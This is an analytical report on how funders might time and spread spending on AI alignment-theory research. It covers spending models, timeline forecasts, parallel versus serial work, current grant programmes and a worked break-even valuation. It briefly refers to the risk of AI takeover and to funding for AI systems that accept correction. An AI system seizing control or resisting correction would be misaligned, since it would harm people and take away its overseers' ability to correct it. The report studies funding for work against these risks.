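As of December 2026, no published work appears to show an AI system settling a major open question in an alignment-theory agenda. The nearest examples are more modest. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory behind FairBot in Lean, with an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. Christiano says ARC's researchers use AI extensively but doesn't credit it with a particular result. Li and colleagues mention no AI contribution to their protocol.

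AI has also helped write the agendas. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, Levine said that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey. If those problems are good, AI systems need less human direction than Nesov assumed, and s is lower. Poor problems would support Nesov's case for human guidance.

A funder could test this cheaply. If an attempt costs $2,000, giving 50 of the existing problems to a public model would cost $100,000, plus the time of people able to judge the answers. Running the model with and without the researchers' unfinished notes would show how much the notes help and provide the first direct evidence about s.

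## How fast to spend, and on how many lines of research

A funder who decides against that $100,000 test can keep the money invested. Unspent money is also an option, because the funder can put it into any later project. It earns interest, and for alignment purposes it expires on the need date. As before, calculations without a named source are original.

Suppose the money grows by 10 percent a year and twice the money buys twice the research. A funder who waits a year can buy 1.1 times as much, unless the need date arrives first. If the mean need date is 15 years away, a dollar saved for a year is worth 1.10 × 0.94 = 1.03 times a dollar spent today. If it is five years away, the saved dollar is worth 0.90 times a dollar spent today. The maturity lag doesn't affect this comparison, because it is the same for a project started now as for one started next year.

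### Cook and Corlouer's model

In practice, the first million dollars usually buys more research than the hundredth, and a little research may achieve nothing if the problem needs a lot. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, included both effects in a model of a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. In its simplest form, the model has three equations:

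dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) · 1/(1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

The funder has capital M, which grows at rate r, and spends x per year. This spending adds to a stock of research, R. The exponent on spending, η, is below 1, so returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3, so doubling yearly spending speeds up research by only 23 percent.

The fraction in the third equation is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. It follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while R is far below R₀, reaching one half at R₀ and then levelling off near one. The constant l sets the curve's steepness. U is the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, weighted by p(t), the funder's probability distribution for when AGI arrives. The funder plans x year by year to maximize U, and any money left when AGI arrives adds nothing to U.

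The full model has about 40 parameters and adds a second stock, influence over AI developers, which loses value faster than research and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence combine into "preparedness", which replaces R in the S-shaped curve. For a funder of theory, influence corresponds roughly to the chance that a developer adopts the result. The best plans split the money about equally between research and influence, though different guesses about diminishing returns could easily change that.

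### What the model recommended in 2022

The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 percent (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 percent (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The highest and lowest spending rates both occur when the problem is hard, probably because a funder with a median AI timeline of 2030 has no time to let the money grow, while one with a 2050 median can save for a larger effort later. The choice of rate matters most under short timelines. Compared with spending a fixed 4 percent a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39 percent (in relative terms) with medium difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent with a hard problem and a 2050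 median.

These results date from 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed that funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, had about $4 billion for AI safety and were spending at most 3 percent of it a year. They expected this capital to grow by 20 percent a year at first and eventually by 8.5 percent. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks later. Cook also described his parameter values as guesses, some made after about five minutes' thought.

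A version added that November drew nearly all the parameters at random from wide ranges and allowed the capital to shrink. In this version, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent after. That was still more than funders were spending, but far below 35 percent.

Another version of the model replaces money with a stock of capacity, including skills, people and trust. People can build capacity by investing in it, or use it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. In this version, if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, they should use at most about 3 percent of it a year on such work at first, compared with 5 to 10 percent if the median is 2030. Training alignment theorists would count as building capacity, which is the better choice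 in this model while AGI is still far off.

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a warning from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. A six-month warning, during which the funder could spend 10 percent of the remaining money, raised the expected chance of success by 36 percent. A one-year warning, during which the funder could spend 20 percent, raised it by 56 percent. The prospect of a warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

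The economist Phil Trammell found a flaw in this part of the model. The model raises research spending to the power of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so the unit of spending can determine whether the same sum appears to achieve more before the warning or after it. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, $100 million is 100. Then 100^0.3 is 4.0 and 100^0.05 is 1.3, so the money achieves less after the warning. If spending is measured in billions, the same sum is 0.1 and the figures are 0.50 and 0.89, so the money achieves more after the warning. The rates in the table assume no warning, so this flaw doesn't affect them, but it makes the 36 and 56 percent gains unreliable.

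### If money is still useful after AGI

In a simpler model of the same choice, the best spending rates are much lower. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Too little research leads to extinction. With enough, the funder benefits from any money left over, though each extra dollar adds less.

If the median AGI date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is only 5 percent a year in the first decade.

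An earlier draft of this model treated leftover money as worthless, as Cook and Corlouer's model does. In that draft, the funder spent much more, and under some conditions spent everything at once. The choice between 5 and 30 percent therefore depends partly on what else the funder could do with the money. A foundation that also funds global health should spend more slowly on alignment than one that exists only to prevent an AI catastrophe. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending.

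### Betting against one's own forecast

Some people who expect AGI soon still prefer work that will help only if AGI comes late, because they think they can achieve little if it comes soon. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines, and it is seldom the best strategy in their model. It is best only if the chance of success is low now but rises steeply at a level of preparedness achievable within a few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little.

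An example shows why the S-shaped curve sometimes favours the wager. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving early and a 20 percent chance of arriving late. Money spent now adds 20 units of research in either case. Saved money adds nothing if AGI comes early and 80 units if it comes late. The curve's steepness, l, is 0.1.

| Chance of success without further research | If the funder spends now | If the funder saves |
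|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 45% | 28% |
| 0.1 percent | 0.7% | 15% |

In the first row, spending another 20 units more than quadruples the chance of success, so the funder should spend at once. In the second row, the same 20 units barely raise the chance of success, so it is better to wait and bet on the unlikely case that AI arrives late.

A funder with short timelines who pays for a ten-year theory project makes a similar bet but spends the money now. The bet makes sense if faster methods can barely improve the chance of success. A funder who thinks that testing and better training could raise that chance from 10 to 45 percent within a few years should pay for those first.

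In the model, it is occasionally better to make the opposite bet and spend fast despite a median AI timeline of 2050. This happens when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by anyone else. This is harmless if outsiders do little research, but if they do a lot, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also treats safety research and AI capabilities as independent, so AI systems never make research cheaper. Cook and Corlouer expected this to make little difference, but that no longer looks right for theory after the proofs of 2026. If the price of theory research keeps falling, the model understates the case for saving money to spend later.

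### What it is worth to know the timeline

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. He compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium ones (median 2039). According to his summary, if a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines switches to short ones, changing the spending plan to match raises the chance of success by 40 percent. For a switch the other way, the gain is 20 percent.

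In Cook's detailed results, unlike in the summary, the larger gain comes from correcting a plan made for short timelines. If timelines are medium, replacing that plan with the right one raises the score from 0.127 to 0.172, or 35 percent. If timelines are short, replacing a plan made for medium timelines raises it from 0.178 to 0.213, or 20 percent. Cook also concludes that people who are very sure of short timelines have the most to gain from checking, so the summary has probably swapped the two cases. The detailed results also fit the options view, because money spent too soon can't be spent later.

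A funder gains almost nothing by revising its plan after a small change in its beliefs, such as moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in short timelines. The latest forecasts should therefore change the budgets of funders who were confident that AGI was far off, but not those of funders who were already unsure.

### Why money cannot always shorten the lag

In Cook and Corlouer's equations, enough money can produce any amount of research in any length of time, but the cost rises steeply as the time shortens. With η at 0.3, doing ten years' research in five takes about ten times the yearly budget, or five times the original total cost. Doing it in one year takes 215 times the original total.

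Cook and Corlouer also tried making the price of research depend on how much already exists. When research is highly parallel, each advance opens up more questions that people can work on at once, so further progress becomes cheaper. When it is highly serial, progress depends on a few problems that few people can solve, so further progress becomes more expensive. In both cases the best plan was to spend faster than with a constant price. They found the serial result surprising and left it for later work. Even in the serial case, their model sets no minimum duration for research, because more money always speeds it up.

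Some steps can't begin until others have finished. For example, a developer can rely on a proof that honesty wins at the equilibrium of a debate only if training comes close enough to that equilibrium. AISI asks whether learning theory could detect when a model is stuck at a local minimum, where small changes no longer help even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Theorists have to decide how close training must get before they can design a test. Engineers need that test before they can check a real training run, and a developer will want the results before relying on the guarantee.

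Suppose the sequential steps take six years, and another four team-years of work can be split among any number of teams but must be done before or after those steps.

| Teams | Maturity lag | Chance of being in time, mean need date 5 years | Chance of being in time, mean need date 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 8 years | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 7 years | 0.25 | 0.63 |
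| No limit | 6 years | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The second team raises the chance by about 7 percentage points in either case. After the fourth, even an unlimited number of further teams would add only 4 or 5 points. Starting a year earlier helps however many teams there are.

Some alignment researchers think the serial part is much longer. In one toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, work that completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the view that new concepts can take a generation to mature, because people often have to grow up with a flawed theory before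 they can replace it.

AI systems might shorten a serial step by thinking faster, but running more copies of them would not. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that in automated research generally, adding simulated researchers may produce a slower acceleration or none if they can't usefully divide the work. It also notes that AI systems could improve their research judgement much faster than people do, which would help even with work that can't be divided.

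### Several lines at once

The same alignment researchers observe that skilled newcomers to the field tend to start a direction of their own instead of speeding up someone else's. If so, a larger budget mainly buys more lines of research. When each of n lines has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten lines of research each have an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. Each new line adds less than the one before, because it raises the total only if all the earlier ones fail. The first adds 5 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.2 and the fiftieth adds 0.4.

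This gives a rule for when to stop adding lines. Suppose each line costs $10 million, the first success is worth $1 billion, and later successes add nothing. The funder should pay for 32 lines, which together have an 81 percent chance of at least one success. If the first success is worth only $400 million, it should pay for 14.

It is generous to assume that the ten lines succeed or fail independently. In every row of the next table, each line on its own still has a 5 percent chance of success.

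| How the ten lines are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| Five rest on an assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true, and five on its opposite | 41% |
| All ten rest on one assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true | 33% |
| All ten rest on one assumption with a 10 percent chance of being true | 10% |

If every line of research rests on the same assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed the chance that the assumption is true, however many lines a funder adds. Backing two schools that contradict each other gives slightly better odds than backing two independent ones, because one of them must be right about the disputed point. A funder who trusts one group of theorists to choose every project may end up near the bottom of the table without noticing.

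Vonortas and Linquiti (2011), in *Real Option Valuation of R&D Projects*, give examples of both kinds of connection. If two investigators hold incompatible views of the same phenomenon, at most one can be right, so the success of one project makes the other's failure more likely. If power companies perfected carbon capture, wind and solar research might both fail commercially, whatever their technical merits. Good enough fallback methods could likewise make every line of alignment theory unnecessary.

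Vonortas and Linquiti add that diversification reduces risk less for options than for shares. A failed option loses only its premium, so its loss can't fully offset another option's very large gain. This matters little to a funder of alignment theory, who cares more about getting at least one success than about earning a steady return.

All the lines also face the same need date, so their chances of finishing in time are not independent. Suppose 60 lines each have a ten-year lag and an independent 5 percent chance of producing a result if there is time. At a mean need date of 15 years, the chance that there is time is 51 percent, and the chance of at least one success in time is 49 percent. Multiplying each line's chance by 0.51 and then treating the 60 as independent would wrongly give 79 percent. At a mean of five years, the correct figure is 13 percent and the mistaken one is 33 percent.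 Lines with different lags would protect the funder better than more lines with the same lag.

Testing a shared assumption before funding the lines that depend on it can save money. In the last row of the table, ten lines at $10 million each cost $100 million. Suppose a $2 million study could settle whether the assumption is true. The funder would then spend an average of $12 million for the same 10 percent chance, because nine times out of ten the study would find the assumption false and the lines would not be funded. For this reason, it is worth paying early to find out whether training converges, since the answer would help with any oversight method whose guarantee depends on reaching an equilibrium. The study would still have to be quick, or the harm from delay could outweigh the savings.

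### What funders are paying for now

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, is the clearest example of spreading money across many lines of research. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026.

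Not all of this is theory. The project closest to theory, among those AISI describes, is by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. They are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including how designers might shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome of training easier to predict. They will analyse the algorithm and test it at scale.

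OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million). Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the grant as diversification, arguing that the field needs "uncorrelated" work in case today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. By that standard, a line of theory should differ both from what the AI companies already do and from other theory.

In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for a second round of its Alignment Project would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The team that ran the project helped found Resolution, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. AISI doesn't give a reason for the change, so it may be unrelated to Resolution's founding.

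Resolution has since received a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in AI safety. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the full $160 million is more than four times the £27 million the Alignment Project awarded.

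The grant comes in stages, but the published conditions for the second stage concern the organisation's growth, not its research results. Resolution could qualify by hiring well and using a great deal of computing power, without producing a useful theorem. Its research would face a harder test when it seeks the larger sums it hopes for. Its lines of research will also share staff, tools and leadership, so they are more likely to fail together than 60 separate teams would be.

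No funder appears to publish a total for alignment theory. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists two smaller efforts that may count toward it. Coefficient Giving has made a $10 million grant for an institute that the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, and the Corrigibility Research Fund has awarded $132,000 in grants and $75,000 in prizes for work on AI systems that accept correction. Together with Resolution and the Alignment Project, they total a little over $200 million, though some of that is for experiments and much of it is for use over several years.

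Manifund's estimates for all the funders it lists total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, and the second includes Coefficient Giving's spending on other catastrophic risks. Theory is probably a small part of either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts events in the field's history and finds that the share about foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026.

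Funding may soon grow much further, as Resolution expects large donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. This weakens the case for saving, because money held back until 2028 may have to compete with much more money for the same few theorists. Forethought likewise suggests that on long timelines the field could accumulate resources but lack good ways to spend them. Later donors will be able to fund more lines of research and more computing power, but they can't make up for lost time on work that must be done in sequence. A funder with a limited budget could therefore pay for the slow first steps now and leave work that many teams can share to later donors.

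## A worked valuation under short, medium and long timelines

Suppose a funder is considering a single theory project that starts with a small first stage. The project and its figures are invented to show how the parts of the option fit together, and they don't estimate the value of any real line of research. As before, calculations without a named source are this report's own.

| Step | Cost | Time | Chance of success |
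|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: find definitions and test the main assumption | $20 million | 2 years | 0.2 |
| Stage two: develop the full theory | $80 million | 6 years | 0.3 |
| Adoption by a developer | Deducted from V | 2 years | 0.25 |

The funder pays for stage two only if stage one succeeded and the need date has not passed. The funder commits each stage's budget when that stage begins. There is a 0.2 chance that fallback methods fall short and developers need the theory, and the 0.25 in the table applies to those cases. V is the theory's value, net of adoption costs, if developers need it and adopt it in time. The valuation uses no discounting.

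### The break-even value

With a constant hazard rate λ, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

20 + 0.2 × e^(−2λ) × 80

and the chance that the project pays off is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25 × e^(−10λ) = 0.003 × e^(−10λ)

The project breaks even when V equals the first figure divided by the second.

| Mean need date | Expected cost | Chance of paying off | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $31 million | 1 in 2,460 | $76 billion |
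| 15 years | $34 million | 1 in 650 | $22 billion |
| 40 years | $35 million | 1 in 430 | $15 billion |

The expected cost is similar in all three cases because four in five projects end after stage one, whatever the timeline. The break-even value differs by a factor of five, mainly because the need date is much less likely to be at least ten years away if its mean is five years.

The right to stop greatly reduces the required V. A funder who had to pay for both stages regardless would spend $100 million, and V would have to reach $246 billion on short timelines, $65 billion on medium or $43 billion on long. A funder who could stop but did so after only half of the failed first stages would need a V of $40 billion on medium timelines, almost twice the original figure.

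If stage one succeeds, the minimum V needed to justify continuing to stage two is lower, at $26 billion on short timelines, $9 billion on medium ones and $7 billion on long ones. With short timelines and a V of $50 billion, the funder should therefore not start this project but should take over an identical one whose first stage has already succeeded at someone else's expense.

### Which forecasts the three cases resemble

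With a mean of five years, the median need date is about mid-2030. With a mean of 15 years, it is early 2037, close to Toby Ord's median of 2038.

The 40-year case is close to the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, if the need date is when AGI arrives by their definition. Multiplying their 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 by their conditional forecasts gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A constant hazard with a mean of 40 years gives 28, 45 and 62 percent for the same years.

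The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a shorter timeline than any of these cases. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. If developers need a solution by then, even a mean of two years overstates the time available, and that mean already raises the break-even V to about $1.3 trillion.

A funder who gives the three original cases equal weight should divide their average cost by their average chance of paying off, which gives a break-even V of $23 billion. Averaging the three break-even values instead gives $38 billion, which is too high because it overweights the short case.

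### Changing one assumption at a time

The break-even V is a switching value, the British finance ministry's term for the level of a key variable at which a proposal stops being value for money. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works one out for an imaginary public service project, which needs an initial investment of £2 million and would break even if that rose to £2.58 million. The guidance also shows how far the project's net value falls when one cost rises by 20 percent or 40 percent and everything else stays the same.

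The next table does the same for the theory project. Each row makes one change to the original assumptions, except the third, which keeps the second row's change and also lowers the price.

| Assumption | Break-even V, mean 5 years | Mean 15 years | Mean 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $76bn | $22bn | $15bn |
| AI cuts stage two to one year at the same cost | $28bn | $16bn | $13bn |
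| AI also cuts the cost of stage two by 90 percent | $19bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| Chance of need is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 | $38bn | $22bn | $30bn |
| Unfinished work keeps a tenth of its value | $54bn | $21bn | $15bn |
| Every stage takes and costs half as much again | $289bn | $45bn | $25bn |
| Costs and benefits are discounted at 3 percent | $115bn | $42bn | $44bn |

**Faster research** helps most when time is short. On short timelines, finishing stage two in one year instead of six cuts the break-even V by almost two thirds, and the lower price then cuts it by another third. On long timelines, speed cuts it by only about an eighth, and the lower price matters more. These rows assume that the AI systems are available when stage two begins and that their arrival doesn't bring the need date closer. If it does, the rows make the project look better than it is, especially on short timelines.

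**The chance of need** probably falls as timelines lengthen. Forethought expects less takeover risk on longer timelines, but the 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in the table are invented. With these values, medium timelines become the most favourable, because short timelines still leave little time and on long timelines developers are more likely to manage without the theory.

That ranking holds over a fairly wide range. If the chance of need is 0.2 on medium timelines, long timelines rank higher only if their chance of need is above about 0.14, and short timelines only if theirs is above about 0.69. Forethought's advice to funders also favours scenarios around 2035, though partly for other reasons.

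Discounting affects the ranking similarly, because the benefit comes only at the need date. At a 3 percent discount rate, the medium and long cases are worth almost the same.

**Delays and overruns** raise the break-even V most on short timelines, where it nearly quadruples. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's main guide to judging spending proposals, requires officials to correct for optimism at the outset by raising estimated costs and durations and lowering estimated benefits. The size of the correction should be based on past forecasting errors on similar work. Nobody has a record of such errors for alignment theory, so the 50 percent in the table is a guess, and the row leaves benefits unchanged.

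### When unfinished work starts to count

Unfinished work keeps a fraction s of its value. The row for such work sets s at 0.1, the figure implied by a comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*.

The calculation assumes that unfinished work can be inherited only from the end of year two, and only if stage one has succeeded. If the need date falls after that but before year ten, the work is worth a tenth of V, provided that stage two would have succeeded and the usual conditions of need and adoption hold. If the need date falls during stage one, the work is worth nothing.

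On short timelines, this reduces the break-even V from $76 billion to $54 billion. It barely changes the figure on long timelines, where the need date seldom interrupts the work. The point at which interrupted work starts to count matters as much as the fraction. If it counts only once the theory is complete and awaiting adoption, from year eight, the short-timeline figure is $72 billion. But AI systems might be able to use good definitions from stage one even if the human researchers' own approach to stage two would have failed. If those definitions are worth a tenth of V whether or not stage two would have succeeded, the figure falls to $33 billion.

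### What moves the answer most

On short timelines, time is the most important input. Each year cut from stage two or from adoption lowers the break-even V by 18 percent if the mean need date is five years away, 6 percent if it is 15 years away, and 2 percent if it is 40 years away. Shortening either step has the same effect, so the better choice is the one that costs less to shorten.

On medium and long timelines, the probabilities matter more. Halving any one of three probabilities doubles the break-even V: the chance that stage two succeeds, the chance that developers need the theory, and the chance that they adopt it. Halving the chance that stage one succeeds raises the break-even V by only 59 percent on medium timelines, because the funder then pays for stage two less often.

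All of these probabilities are guesses, so the break-even V of $22 billion on medium timelines is much less precise than it looks. If the three that double the answer could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the break-even V could be anywhere from about $0.8 billion to $600 billion. That range is much wider than the difference between short and long timelines. *The Green Book* recommends real options analysis for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities it needs can introduce "spurious accuracy".

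A few people have published estimates that can be compared with the guesses in this example. One grant-maker who assessed agent foundations thought a mature version had about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI, if researchers did little other alignment work. After allowing for other approaches, he lowered this to about 10 percent. His figure corresponds roughly to the combined chance of need and adoption, which is 5 percent in the example. Using 10 percent instead would halve every break-even value in the first table, bringing the one for medium timelines to $11 billion.

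In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano gives his own organisation about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. This is more hopeful than the example, where the chance that a theory is finished and in use before the need date, if a developer is willing to adopt it, is about 3 percent on medium timelines and under 1 percent on short ones. Christiano also gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down, which is close to the example's chance of need. With his 10 percent for success in time, 25 percent for need and the example's other figures, the break-even V on medium timelines falls to about $5 billion.

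Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI takeover by 0.4 percentage points, from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, including some smaller benefits besides its main goals. The invented project would lower the risk by only 0.15 percentage points on medium timelines, even if its theory removed all danger whenever developers needed and adopted it. Christiano made his estimate just after choosing to lead the work, so a funder might want to discount it, but the example is pessimistic by comparison.

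He also sees a significant chance that, if ARC's approach fails, the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. A quicker first stage would considerably lower the invented project's break-even V. If stage one took one year and cost $10 million, with the same chance of success, the break-even V would be $47 billion on the short timeline, $15 billion on the medium and $11 billion on the long. A funder can influence the length of stage one, unlike most of the other inputs, by asking researchers to start with the step most likely to fail.

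No comparable estimate exists for the chance of adoption. That chance affects the valuation as much as the chance that stage two succeeds, so a funder who investigates only the mathematics will leave much of the uncertainty unresolved.

### Why breaking even is a low bar

At the $10 million per American life that Jones uses, $22 billion is the value of about 2,200 lives. If V comes entirely from lowering the risk of extinction, and the funder counts only the 340 million people in the United States, the theory would have to reduce that risk by about one in 150,000 when developers need and adopt it. On short timelines, it would have to reduce the risk by about one in 45,000. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously will think a successful theory could reduce it by more than that, so the project passes in all three original cases.

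The test compares the project only with leaving the money unspent. *The Green Book* instead defines opportunity cost as the value of the next best alternative use, and tells officials not to judge value for money by whether a benefit-cost ratio passes a threshold.

Suppose V is $50 billion and timelines are medium. The theory project has an expected benefit of $77 million and an expected cost of $34 million, so its expected gain is $43 million. If the same $34 million could pay for a programme of better tests with a 1 percent chance of an equally valuable result, that programme's expected gain would be $466 million. The tests' expected benefit per dollar is 6.5 times that of the theory project, whatever the size of V.

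The theory project could be the better choice if other funders have already paid for the most useful tests. The next $34 million of testing might then have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of an equally valuable result, compared with about one in 650 for the theory project. A funder needs to know what the next dollar would buy in each field, and average past returns may be a poor guide to that.

OpenAI says typical awards from the Alignment Project are between £50,000 and £1 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the $20 million for stage one could instead pay for about 15 of the largest awards or about 300 of the smallest. The $20 million is also more than half of the £27 million that AISI reports for the whole fund. Some of the smaller projects could themselves be first stages, each testing a different assumption, and the funder could stop each one separately.
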